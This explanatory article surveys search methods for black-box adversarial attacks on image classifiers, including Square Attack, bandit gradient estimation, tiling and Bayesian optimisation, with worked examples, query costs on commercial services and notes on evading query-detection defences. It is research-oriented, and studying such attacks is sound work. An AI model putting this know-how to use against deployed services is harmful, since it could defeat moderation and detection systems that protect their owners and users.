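# Bayesian optimisation, evolutionary algorithms and meta-learning as search methods for black-box adversarial attacks

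## What a black-box attack is and how its queries are counted

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although a person would still recognise the input. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "evasion attack" for creating such inputs against a model already in use. It dates demonstrations of these attacks to 2004 for spam filters and 2013 for deep neural networks.

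In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, as any customer of an online image-labelling service can. The attack is therefore a search in which the attacker tries a change to the input, reads the answer and decides what to try next. Bayesian optimisation, evolutionary algorithms and meta-learning are three families of methods for making that decision. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses it to pick the next input. Evolutionary algorithms vary a set of candidate changes and favour the better ones. Meta-learning methods are trained beforehand on other models or earlier attacks to shorten the search on the real target.

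### What the attacker may change and what the attacker can see

The original image x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and y is its true class. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of changes of the same length, whose norm (a measure of its overall size) must not exceed a limit ε. The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so with ε = 0.05 every value may move by up to 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest hardly move. The images within this limit form the ε-ball around x. For ℓ∞ this ball is a cube with one dimension per pixel value, which means 150,528 dimensions for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Attacks use a norm because an algorithm can compute it, but *Consensus-based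 optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) points out that it is only a stand-in for what a human eye would notice.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model predicts any class other than y. A targeted attack is strictly harder because the model must predict one particular wrong class, chosen in advance.

With white-box access the attacker knows the architecture and parameters of the target model, the model under attack. That is enough to compute the gradient, the direction in which changing each pixel value most increases the model's error, and a few steps along it often suffice. With black-box access the attacker has no gradient and must make do with queries. A query is one input sent to the target model, together with the answer it returns. Black-box attacks differ in what that answer contains:

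- In a score-based attack, each answer includes class probabilities or some other numerical scores.
- In a label-only attack, the answer is the predicted class and nothing else. Many papers say "decision-based" or "hard-label".
- In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate classifier, a stand-in model held locally with full access, and sends only the finished image to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake. The search itself uses no queries and gets no feedback.

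Real services do not always fit these categories. Google's Cloud Vision service, for example, returned scores for only some of its top labels, and the number varied from image to image. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, treated this as a separate "partial-information" setting and measured how many more queries an attack needs when it has less information. They ran targeted attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, with ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all class probabilities visible, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with the top label alone. All three attacks estimate gradients in the same way, so most of that 200-fold increase is due to the missing scores. Later label-only methods need far fewer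 queries.

### The margin

A score-based attacker can tell whether a failed attempt came close. The usual measure of closeness is the margin, the log-probability of the best wrong class minus the log-probability of the true class:

f(δ) = max over k ≠ y of log p_k(x + δ) − log p_y(x + δ)

Here p_k is the probability that the model assigns to class k. The margin is negative while the true class has the highest probability, and positive once the untargeted attack has succeeded. If the model returns raw scores before they are normalised into probabilities, the difference between two raw scores gives the same number, because normalising subtracts the same constant from every raw score to give the log-probabilities. For a targeted attack on class t, the attacker uses log p_t minus the log-probability of the most probable other class.

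The attack is then the optimisation problem of maximising f(δ) over all δ in the ε-ball for which x + δ is still a valid image. Many papers equivalently flip the sign and minimise a loss. The attacker does not need to reach the maximum, though, and stops at the first δ with f(δ) > 0. An optimiser that is very good at refining a solution may therefore have no advantage over a crude one that makes f positive early.

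A label-only attacker learns only the sign of f, so many label-only attacks start from an image that the model already misclassifies and shrink its distance to x while keeping the answer wrong. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) formulates these attacks this way.

### A small example

A problem with two unknowns is enough to follow every method by hand. Divide an image into a left and a right tile. The attacker adds one constant, ε·z1, to every pixel value in the left tile and another, ε·z2, to every value in the right tile, with z1 and z2 both between −1 and 1. Any such choice respects the ℓ∞ limit. Suppose that the margin is

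f(z) = 0.6·z1 + 0.3·z2 − 0.8

The attacker does not know this formula and can only query f at chosen points. At z = (0, 0), the unaltered image, the margin is −0.8, so the model gives the true class e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times the probability of the next most likely class. At (1, 1), the margin is 0.1 and the attack narrowly succeeds.

The attack can succeed only near that corner. If z1 = 1, z2 must exceed 2/3, and if z2 = 1, z1 must exceed 5/6. The successful region is a triangle with legs 1/6 and 1/3 and area 1/36, inside a square of area 4. A point drawn uniformly at random from the square lands in the triangle with probability 1/144, so random guessing needs 144 queries on average.

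### Why queries are the scarce resource

An attacker has more reason to limit queries than computing time on their own machine, because queries run through someone else's system, and the owner can charge for them, slow them down or notice them.

In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues gave the example of Clarifai, which charged $2.40 per thousand queries to its commercial detector of indecent images after a free allowance. At that price, an attack of a million queries would have cost $2,400. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes an attack on large models that read images and text together, and estimates the cost of its 121 queries per image at $0.154 for GPT-5, $0.207 for Gemini-3.5-Flash and $0.213 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is $1.27 to $1.76 per thousand queries, still more than half of Clarifai's 2018 price. At those rates, an experiment that spent 10,000 queries on each of 1,000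 images would cost $13,000 to $18,000. A variant of the attack sends all 121 queries to a local stand-in model, so the provider charges nothing.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on four commercial image-labelling services. Calls to these services cost too much to run every rival attack, so they compared theirs there only with the strongest rival from their laboratory tests.

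A service's rate limit determines the minimum time an attack needs to make its queries. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the limits of commercial face-recognition services. Microsoft's Azure Face allows 20 transactions a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers, and commercial plans for Face++ start at about 3 a second. An attack of 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours on Azure's free tier and about 17 minutes on a paid one. That delay would deter few attackers, but the 2.7 million queries of the early label-only attack would take about three days even at the paid rate.

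Detection may be the tightest limit, because an attack typically sends long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. Some defences record past queries and look for such patterns. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) notes that these defences limit how many queries an attacker can make, however patient or well funded the attacker is. The limit depends on the attack, and Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a defence of this kind, detected none of theirs. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) stresses that some queries are riskier than others, since an image that a moderation system flags can lead to the suspension of the account.

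Attacks on commercial services have succeeded despite these obstacles. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision using a photograph of skiers, with "dog" as the target label. The service returned scores only for its top labels, and "dog" was not among them, so a search from the skiing photograph would have had no target score to improve. They started instead from a photograph of a dog and moved it towards the skiing photograph in small steps, alternately tightening the limit on the distance between the two and changing the image to raise the score for "dog". The final image looked like the skiers and stayed within ε = 0.1 of the skiing photograph in every pixel value, but the service labelled it "Dog" with a score of 91%. The scores were neither probabilities nor raw network outputs, and Google published no full list of labels, so the attack worked without an exact margin.

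By 2026, attacks needed far fewer queries, at least for the easier untargeted task. On the four services that Liu and colleagues attacked, their label-only method typically needed 10 to 20 queries, while the rival method needed tens or hundreds.

### The baseline: random search

A search method designed to use queries efficiently should outperform a simple baseline, random search. Random search keeps the best perturbation found so far, queries a random alteration of it, and keeps the alteration only if the margin has risen. Blind guessing is too weak a baseline because each guess ignores all the earlier ones.

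In the two-tile example, a run might start at (0, 0) with margin −0.80. The first proposal, (0.5, −0.2), gives −0.56 and replaces the starting point. The next, (0.1, 0.3), gives −0.65, so the search discards it and stays at (0.5, −0.2). Then (0.9, 0.2) gives −0.20, (1, 0.5) gives −0.05 and (0.9, 0.9) gives 0.01, which is a success after six queries, including the one at the starting point. This run is lucky, but it shows that the search can use fewer queries than the 144 guesses because each accepted step places the next proposal near a better point.

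Fu and colleagues write the standard score-based attack as exactly this loop, with an interchangeable proposal generator. On that view, a more elaborate method is justified only if it generates better proposals. They also note that a generator may send several queries before it proposes anything, so the number of iterations can be well below the number of queries, and only the queries count against the attacker's budget.

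Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a very simple version as a baseline for the field. It picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions and either adds it to the image or subtracts it. They implemented the attack in fewer than 20 lines of code and demonstrated it on Google Cloud Vision. Its weakness is that each step is small and, because the directions are perpendicular, later steps cannot undo earlier mistakes.

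Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced *Square Attack*, the strong form of random search. It works as follows for the ℓ∞ norm.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random. Query the result.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, draw one sign at random and set every value of that channel inside the square to its original value plus or minus ε, according to the sign. Clip anything that falls outside the valid range from 0 to 1.
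3. Query the new image. Keep the square if the margin has improved and otherwise restore the previous image.
4. Stop as soon as the margin is above zero or the queries run out. If neither has happened, return to step 2.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the attack makes coarse progress early and refines it later. At first each square covers 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. With 10,000 queries available, the attack halves that area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 iterations and four more times after that, down to squares of 3 by 3.

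Two choices account for much of the attack's strength. The first is to use the whole perturbation limit at every step. Apart from clipping, every value in the perturbation is +ε or −ε, so the search visits only the corners of the ε-cube. Earlier work had found that successful ℓ∞ perturbations tend to lie at these corners. In the two-tile example, restricting both tiles to −1 or 1 leaves four candidates, one of which succeeds, so even random guessing takes only 4 queries on average.

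The other choice is the shape. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, over the picture. A filter can respond most strongly to a change that fills its window, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the most complete windows. A block of 10 by 10 pixels contains 64 windows of 3 by 3, while a strip of 5 by 20 contains 54. In a test on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with the same number of pixels scattered at random, and the mean number of queries rose from 73 to 339.

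Neither choice involves learning from the answers. Square Attack uses each answer for a single comparison and keeps no record of which squares failed or by how much. That leaves room for methods that store and use more of this information. It also means that a good share of the apparent search skill in this field may be knowledge of images and networks, built into the proposals before the first query. When Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query-based attacks in a common code base, Square Attack was the best of those based on random search.

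### Success rates, averages and a trap

Researchers normally report an attack's success rate and the mean and median number of queries it uses. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds within the query budget, the largest number of queries allowed per input. Researchers leave out images that the model misclassifies before any attack. A budget of 10,000 queries is customary for score-based attacks on ImageNet. Papers usually compute the mean and median over successful attacks only.

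The mean and median number of queries can differ widely, because a few images that are hard to attack account for most of the queries. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on one network, the median was 1 and the mean was 31. For at least half of the images, the attack succeeded with the striped pattern it starts from.

Leaving failures out of the average is a more serious problem, because the same method can then appear to need fewer queries when its budget is cut. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the blind guesser in the two-tile example succeeds in 99.9% of runs, and its successful runs average 143 queries. With a budget of 100, it succeeds in about half of its runs, and the average drops to 45 because the longer runs now count as failures and are excluded.

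The same effect can reverse a comparison between two attacks. A simple correction is to count each failure as the full budget, since the attacker did use those queries. If s is the success rate, m the mean query count over successes and Q the budget, the mean over all inputs is s·m + (1 − s)·Q. The first two rows below are invented. The others come from tests on ResNet-50 by Liu and colleagues, who compared their attack, DPAttack, with Bounce, an earlier label-only attack. The formula gives the last column.

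| Attack | Budget | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures charged at the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 1,000 | 50% | 50 | 525 |
| B (invented) | 1,000 | 95% | 150 | 192.5 |
| Bounce | 300 | 21% | 54 | 248 |
| DPAttack | 300 | 83.5% | 66 | 105 |

A appears three times as efficient as B when only successes are counted, but B needs well under half as many queries as A when failures are included. The real pair shows the same pattern. Liu and colleagues explain that their attack succeeds on hard images that take many queries, whereas the rival fails on those images, so its average excludes them.

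Andriushchenko and colleagues met the same problem in their ℓ2 tests and handled it differently. On the network Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and failed on 7.1% of images, while the simple attack of Guo and colleagues averaged 651 and failed on 35.5%. Andriushchenko and colleagues then recomputed the averages over only the images on which every compared attack had succeeded, and Square Attack needed fewer queries, 352 against 647. This method is fair to both attacks, but it measures only how fast each one is on the easier images, and adding another attack to the comparison can change the averages.

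Counting a failed attack as having used the full query budget makes the result depend on the budget chosen. The median over all inputs is less sensitive, because it does not depend on the query count assigned to failures as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs. The best measure is the success rate at a series of budgets. In the ResNet-50 tests, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries, while its strongest competitor, ADBA, succeeded on 22.5%. At 5,000 queries both reached 100%, so that figure alone would make them look equally good.

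Success rates from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers may define success differently. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) separates three conditions that a paper may or may not impose: the model must give a wrong label, the attack must stay within a query budget, and the perturbation must stay within ε. It gives the example of two attacks on Inception v3 in the ℓ2 norm, where ZO-ADMM has a higher reported success rate than Square Attack. ZO-ADMM's rate counts any wrong label as a success, however large the perturbation, while Square Attack's also requires the perturbation to stay within ε, so the two rates do not show which attack is stronger.

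## The set of perturbations the attacker searches

The two-tile example has two unknowns, but an attack that can change every value in a 299 by 299 pixel colour image, the input size of the network Inception v3, has 268,203. The number of unknowns largely determines how many queries an attack needs to find a useful direction, which is why many query-efficient attacks begin by reducing it.

### What dimension costs

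The most direct way to recover a gradient from queries is the method of finite differences. The attacker queries the current image, then changes each value slightly in turn, queries again and divides the change in the margin by the change in the value. In the two-tile example this takes three queries. The margin is −0.8 at (0, 0), −0.74 at (0.1, 0) and −0.77 at (0, 0.1), so the slopes are 0.6 and 0.3, and a fourth query at (1, 1) succeeds. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) points out that the same procedure needs 268,204 queries for a single gradient on Inception v3. An attack usually takes several steps, each of which needs a new gradient.

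The attacker can instead change all values at once along k random directions and measure the slope along each. The attacker then learns only the part of the gradient that lies in the space these directions span. In d dimensions, the expected squared cosine between that part and the full gradient is k/d, where a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 100 directions in 268,203 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.02, and raising it to 0.5 takes about 67,000 directions. The usual estimator averages the directions, each weighted by its measured slope. For Gaussian directions and small steps, its mean squared error is (d + 1)/k times the squared length of the gradient, so the number of queries must grow roughly in proportion to d to keep the error constant.

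A poor gradient estimate can be enough to fool a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues took a single gradient step with ε = 0.05 in which a random 20% of the signs were correct and the rest were coin flips, and it fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. They also showed that least squares, the classical way to fit unknowns to measurements, is the best way to estimate the gradient from query results if the attacker has no prior knowledge of it. NES, the estimator behind the 2018 attack on Google Cloud Vision, does nearly as well when there are far fewer queries than dimensions. Large reductions in queries therefore have to come from prior knowledge about the gradient.

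There are also lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs, but they rest on particular assumptions. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider a binary classifier that returns only labels. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After q queries, the attacker must commit to one rule for perturbing every input within an ℓ2 limit. The rule succeeds if it causes at least half the errors that a white-box attacker could cause.

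The proof rests on counting. A series of q yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^q ways, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that no single rule works against more than a share P of the classifiers that training might have produced. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − κ then needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P)

If P is one in a million and the attacker wants to succeed 99% of the time, that means at least 20 queries.

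For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, Głuch and Urbanke constructed a two-dimensional task on which the bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples. An attack can therefore need many queries even in a low dimension if the boundary between the classes is irregular enough. For quadratic neural networks on another artificial task, they argue for a bound proportional to d. Neither result covers an attack on a single image when the attacker can see the classifier's scores. Such an attack can need far fewer than d queries. Square Attack, for example, averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50, whose images have 150,528 values.

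### Tiles and the bandit attack

The simplest way to reduce the dimension is to divide the image into square tiles, keep one number per tile and colour channel, and copy that number to every pixel in the tile (nearest-neighbour enlargement). On Inception v3, a grid of 50 by 50 tiles cuts the number of unknowns 36-fold, to 7,500. Evolution strategies can also use this method, and Ru and colleagues' Bayesian attack sets the reduced dimension automatically.

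Tiles work because neighbouring values in a gradient tend to be similar. Ilyas and colleagues averaged the true gradients for 5,000 ImageNet images over tiles and found that the averaged gradients still pointed in a fairly similar direction to the originals, even with large tiles.

Tiling improves the gradient estimate if the gradient is close enough to its tiled version. Let c be the cosine between the two, and m the number of tile values. With k random directions inside the tiled space, the estimate has a cosine of roughly c·√(k/m) with the true gradient, compared with √(k/d) in the full space. Tiling therefore helps if c is above √(m/d), which is 1/6 for tiles six pixels wide. A gradient of pure noise would be right at this threshold, so any agreement between neighbouring pixels means tiling helps. But the estimate's cosine with the true gradient can never exceed c, however many queries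 the attacker makes.

The bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues builds this prior into its search. It is named after bandit problems, in which a player learns only the payoff of the option just tried. The attack keeps a running guess v of the gradient, with one number per tile and channel.

1. Start with v at zero.
2. Draw a random vector u of the same size. Add a small multiple of u to v to get one candidate direction, and subtract it to get another.
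3. Enlarge both candidates to full size by copying, add a small step along each to the current image, and query both results.
4. Shift v towards the candidate that raised the loss more, by an amount proportional to the difference.
5. Enlarge v, move the image one step along it within the ε-ball, and return to step 2 with the same v.

The attack also uses the prior knowledge that gradients at successive steps are very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. It keeps v from one step to the next because the old guess is still useful after the image has changed.

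Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack with and without tiles on Inception v3, using 10,000 images and a budget of 10,000 queries. In the last column below, each failure counts as 10,000 queries.

| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures charged at the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandit, no tiles | 11.6% | 1,781 | 2,734 |
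| ℓ∞ | Bandit, tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 1,526 |
| ℓ2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 5,367 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit, no tiles | 30.4% | 2,690 | 4,912 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit, tiles | 15.5% | 1,858 | 3,120 |

Replacing NES with the bandit search cuts the mean in the last column by 23% in the ℓ∞ norm and 8% in ℓ2. Adding tiles to the same search cuts it by a further 44% and 36%. Changing the search space therefore reduced the mean more than changing the search method did, although making the changes in a different order might have somewhat changed the size of each reduction.

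### Waves, textures and corners

Tiles have hard edges, but an attacker can build a smoother perturbation from waves. Any image is a sum of cosine or Fourier waves of different frequencies, and the attacker can keep only the low frequencies. For a 224 by 224 colour image, keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction reduces the number of unknowns from 150,528 to 2,352. The simple attack of Guo and colleagues can take its perpendicular directions from a low-frequency cosine basis, and Shukla and colleagues searched a low-frequency Fourier basis using only the model's predicted labels.

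Waves suit the ℓ2 norm because, when they are perpendicular and have unit length, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation equals the ℓ2 norm of its coefficients. They suit the ℓ∞ norm less well. A single wave reaches ±ε only at its crests and troughs, and its average absolute value is about 64% of ε, so it leaves much of the permitted change unused.

Co and colleagues (2019) reduced the dimension much further with procedural noise, the computer-generated textures that films and games use for clouds, wood and marble. A formula with a few parameters, such as the pattern's wavelength, generates a perturbation for the whole image, and the attack searches only those parameters.

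With so few parameters, the attack's success depends mainly on whether the family contains a successful perturbation. Suppose that in the two-tile example both tiles must have the same value t. The margin is then 0.9t − 0.8, which is positive for t above 8/9, and random guessing takes 18 queries on average instead of 144. If the tiles must instead have opposite values, t and −t, the family still has only one parameter, but the margin is 0.3t − 0.8. This never rises above −0.5, so the attack fails even with unlimited queries.

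Restricting the search to the corners of the ε-box, as Square Attack does, reduces the number of possible values for each unknown but not the number of unknowns. If the margin is linear in the perturbation, as in the two-tile example, the box always has a best point at a corner, and flipping one value at a time will find it. At (−1, −1) the margin is −1.7. Flipping the first tile raises it to −0.5, and then flipping the second as well raises it to 0.1, so the attack succeeds on the third query. Guessing corners at random takes 4 queries on average.

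Real margins are only roughly linear, and m values still have 2^m corners, so attacks often combine corners with tiles or other blocks. *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses no blocks and tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for a pixel's three colour values. One full pass over a 224 by 224 image would take about 400,000 queries. In its published tests, *GreedyPixel* needed more queries than several other attacks but less time, because the eight queries can run in parallel. Running them in parallel does not reduce the cost for an attacker who pays per query.

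### Regions that follow the image

The shape of a square does not depend on what the image shows. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces squares with superpixels, which are connected groups of pixels close in both position and colour. Computing the superpixels takes no queries because it needs only the original image.

The attack starts with a perturbation of +ε everywhere and tries flipping the whole image to −ε. It then divides the image into at most 4 superpixels, later 16, 64 and so on, and treats each colour channel separately. At each step it picks an untested region at random, flips the sign of its perturbation and keeps the flip unless the margin falls. Once it has tried every region, it moves to the next, finer division.

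Oe and colleagues also varied the shape of the regions while keeping this search the same, running 500 iterations per image on a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks. Regions that were both compact and uniform in colour gave the highest success rates, which is fairly direct evidence that the choice of regions matters independently of the search.

The superpixel attack improved modestly on existing attacks. Across 19 ImageNet models, most of them trained to resist attacks, its success rate at ε = 4/255 was on average 1.65 percentage points above the best of four existing attacks after 100 iterations and 2.10 points above after 1,000. On an ordinary ResNet-50, its success rate after 100 iterations was 47.5%, below the 50.1% of SignHunter, which flips the signs of rectangular blocks from coarse to fine. After 1,000 iterations, the superpixel attack led with 87.3%, against 84.6% for Square Attack.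 These rates include images that the model misclassified before any attack, which raises every rate but doesn't affect the gaps between attacks. The existing attacks also used different search procedures, so the 2.10 points do not measure the effect of superpixels alone.

### Searching the codes of a generative model

A generator is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The set of possible codes is its latent space. An attacker can vary the code instead of the pixels, so that each query is a realistic image. To alter a given photograph, the attacker must first find a code that reproduces it. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image to a code and rebuild the image from it, provides this code directly.

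*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) describes an evolutionary search over codes of 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 numbers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It reports success rates of up to 35% for digits and 75% for CIFAR-10. The figure for digits is the share of 1.5 million generated images that counted as attacks, not the share of given inputs on which an attack succeeded. The paper also counts an image as an attack if the classifier is merely uncertain between two classes.

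Other attacks search a space of written instructions. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) used a language model to propose edits to the background, weather or materials of a photograph, and an image editor to carry them out. The attack kept combinations of edits that raised the margin. With at most 100 queries per image, it succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images across eight classifiers. Its success rate on ResNet-50 was 94.1%, compared with 18.6% for AdvFlow, which searches the latent space of a generative model, and 46.7% for DifAttack, which searches part of an autoencoder's code.

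This comparison overstates the benefit of searching over instructions. AdvFlow and DifAttack must keep every pixel close to the original, whereas Song and colleagues' edits have no ε limit and only have to pass a language model's check that the picture looks plausible and the main object is unchanged. Being able to add a new sky or change a surface gives the attacker far more freedom. The result shows that classifiers are fragile under realistic edits, but not how many queries the choice of search space would save on the ε-limited problem.

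### Does the space or the search earn the savings?

Published attacks often change both the search space and the search method. If a paper compares Bayesian optimisation on tiles with an evolution strategy on raw pixels and attributes the difference to Bayesian optimisation, most of that difference may come from the tiles. The number of queries needed to estimate a gradient grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, so a 36-fold cut in unknowns could by itself explain a two- to fivefold saving in queries. Measuring how much each change contributes requires experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed.

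The choice of space clearly affects an attack's performance when the search is held fixed. Tiles improved the bandit attack in both norms, and in tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, changing squares of pixels took far fewer queries than changing scattered pixels. The second comparison concerns the shape of each move, because repeated squares of different sizes can still produce very detailed patterns. A method's set of moves belongs partly to its space and partly to its search, and no experiment separates the two completely.

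An attack's success does not depend only on the space it searches. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, ran six score-based attacks in the same space, the latent space of a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. With up to 720 queries per image, the best attack lowered the average accuracy of eleven target classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%, while the worst lowered it only to 70.8%.

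Much of that range comes from the least effective attack, that of Guo and colleagues, which here changes one latent coordinate at a time and so can reach at most 720 of them. Four other attacks (NES, a close relative of NES, SignHunter and the bandit attack) change all coordinates in every query and left accuracies between 12.1% and 16.7%. The finer details of a search seem to matter much less once it changes all coordinates at once, at least in this space and at this budget.

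Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) compare Bayesian optimisation with uniform random sampling in *ATLAS-AL*. For each of five target models, they chose 20 pairs of classes and searched a generator's latent space for images of one class that the model assigned to the other, with 650 queries per pair. Random sampling found at least one such image for 55% to 85% of pairs on the four models for colour photographs, but for only 26% on the model for handwritten digits. Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 90% to 100% of pairs across all five models.

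Random guesses in pixel space would rarely hit a chosen class, so much of the success on colour photographs is due to the generator. Some of those successes may not be genuine attacks, because the images have no original to stay close to and can come to resemble the target class. The digit results show how a good search helps when successful codes are rare. The test used Ru and colleagues' version of Bayesian optimisation, which may have reduced the search space further on its own, so the comparison may not hold the space entirely fixed.

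The best search method can also depend on the space searched. Square Attack was the strongest random-search method in the pixel-space benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, but in the latent space of Chen and colleagues it came fifth of six and left the attacked model with 24.1% accuracy. Square perturbations suit filters that slide over pixels, but this advantage may disappear when the attack alters a latent code that a decoder then turns into an image.

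## Bayesian optimisation and its model of the loss

Unlike Square Attack and the bandit attack, which discard individual answers as they go, Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the margins observed so far. The model predicts the margin at any untried perturbation, with an error bar on each prediction. Computing these predictions takes time on the attacker's own machine but requires no queries, so the attacker can use them to compare thousands of candidates before choosing one to send to the target.

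Bayesian optimisation is popular where a single trial takes a lot of time or money, as in chemical experiments or the tuning of neural networks. Those problems usually have few unknowns, while even a coarse grid of tiles on a photograph has dozens or hundreds. Much of the research on these attacks is therefore about reducing the number of unknowns or adapting the method to handle more of them.

### The loop

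1. Choose a search space with few unknowns, such as a grid of tiles.
2. Query a few random points in that space and record their margins.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, the usual statistical model, to all the recorded margins.
4. Find the point with the highest value of an acquisition function, a rule that scores candidates by their predicted margin and its uncertainty. This step uses no queries.
5. Query that point. If the margin is positive, stop. Otherwise record the answer and return to step 3, until the query budget runs out.

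### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the margins at any set of points as jointly normal, so once the attacker has observed some of them, the formulas for conditional normal distributions give a mean and a variance for each of the others. The covariance between the margins at two points z and z′ is given by a kernel k(z, z′), which is large when the points are close and falls towards zero as they move apart.

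Suppose the attacker has queried the points q₁ to qₙ and received the margins v₁ to vₙ, written together as a list v. Let K be the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the queried points, and k(z) the list of kernel values between a candidate z and each queried point. With a prior mean of zero and exact answers, the prediction at z has mean and variance

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ v

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(z)

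The mean is a weighted sum of the observed margins. The variance starts at its prior value k(z, z) and shrinks as the attacker queries more points near z. For a given kernel, the variance depends only on where the attacker has queried, not on the margins observed there. If the observed margins are noisy, the attacker adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

The simplest common kernel is the squared exponential, exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the points divided by a length scale. Attacks on images mostly use the Matérn-5/2 kernel:

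k(z, z′) = s²·(1 + √5·r + 5r²/3)·exp(−√5·r), with r² = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z′ᵢ)²/ℓᵢ²

Here s² is the prior variance and ℓᵢ is the length scale of unknown i, roughly the distance over which the margin changes substantially. The squared exponential assumes the function is infinitely differentiable, while Matérn-5/2 assumes much less smoothness. The attacker does not know s and ℓᵢ in advance and usually picks the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed margins given those values. Words and graphs have no coordinates to subtract, so attackers need kernels designed for discrete inputs.

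### Acquisition functions

Acquisition functions choose the next query using both the predicted margin and its uncertainty. A search that used only the predicted margin could get stuck near its first good result, while one that used only the uncertainty would map the search space without favouring the promising parts. Most attacks use one of two acquisition functions.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a query would beat the best margin so far, v*, with a worse result counting as zero. For a normal prediction it is

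EI(z) = (μ(z) − v*)·Φ(t) + σ(z)·φ(t), with t = (μ(z) − v*)/σ(z)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and φ its density.

The upper confidence bound is simply μ(z) + β·σ(z). A larger β sends more queries to unexplored places.

Neither rule matches the attacker's goal exactly, because any positive margin is enough. The predicted probability of success, Φ(μ(z)/σ(z)), is a closer match. Gibson and colleagues use this probability as one term of their acquisition function because they want many successful inputs rather than the single best one.

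### The two-tile example

In this example, the squared-exponential kernel has s and the length scale both equal to 1, and the attacker has queried (0, 0) and (1, 0) and found margins of −0.8 and −0.2. These points are one unit apart, so the kernel value between them is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61.

For the candidate (1, 1), the formula puts a weight of 0.61 on the margin at (1, 0) and none on the margin at (0, 0), because with this kernel the observation at (1, 0) makes the one at (0, 0) redundant. The predicted mean is 0.61 × (−0.2) ≈ −0.12. The variance is 1 − 0.61² ≈ 0.63, so the standard deviation is 0.80. For (−1, 0), the weights are 0.83 on (0, 0) and −0.37 on (1, 0), which gives a mean of −0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.74.

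| Candidate | Predicted mean | Deviation | Expected improvement | Upper bound, β = 2 | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.12 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.47 | 0.10 |
| (1, −1) | −0.12 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.47 | −0.50 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.36 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 1.47 | −1.10 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.59 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.89 | −1.40 |

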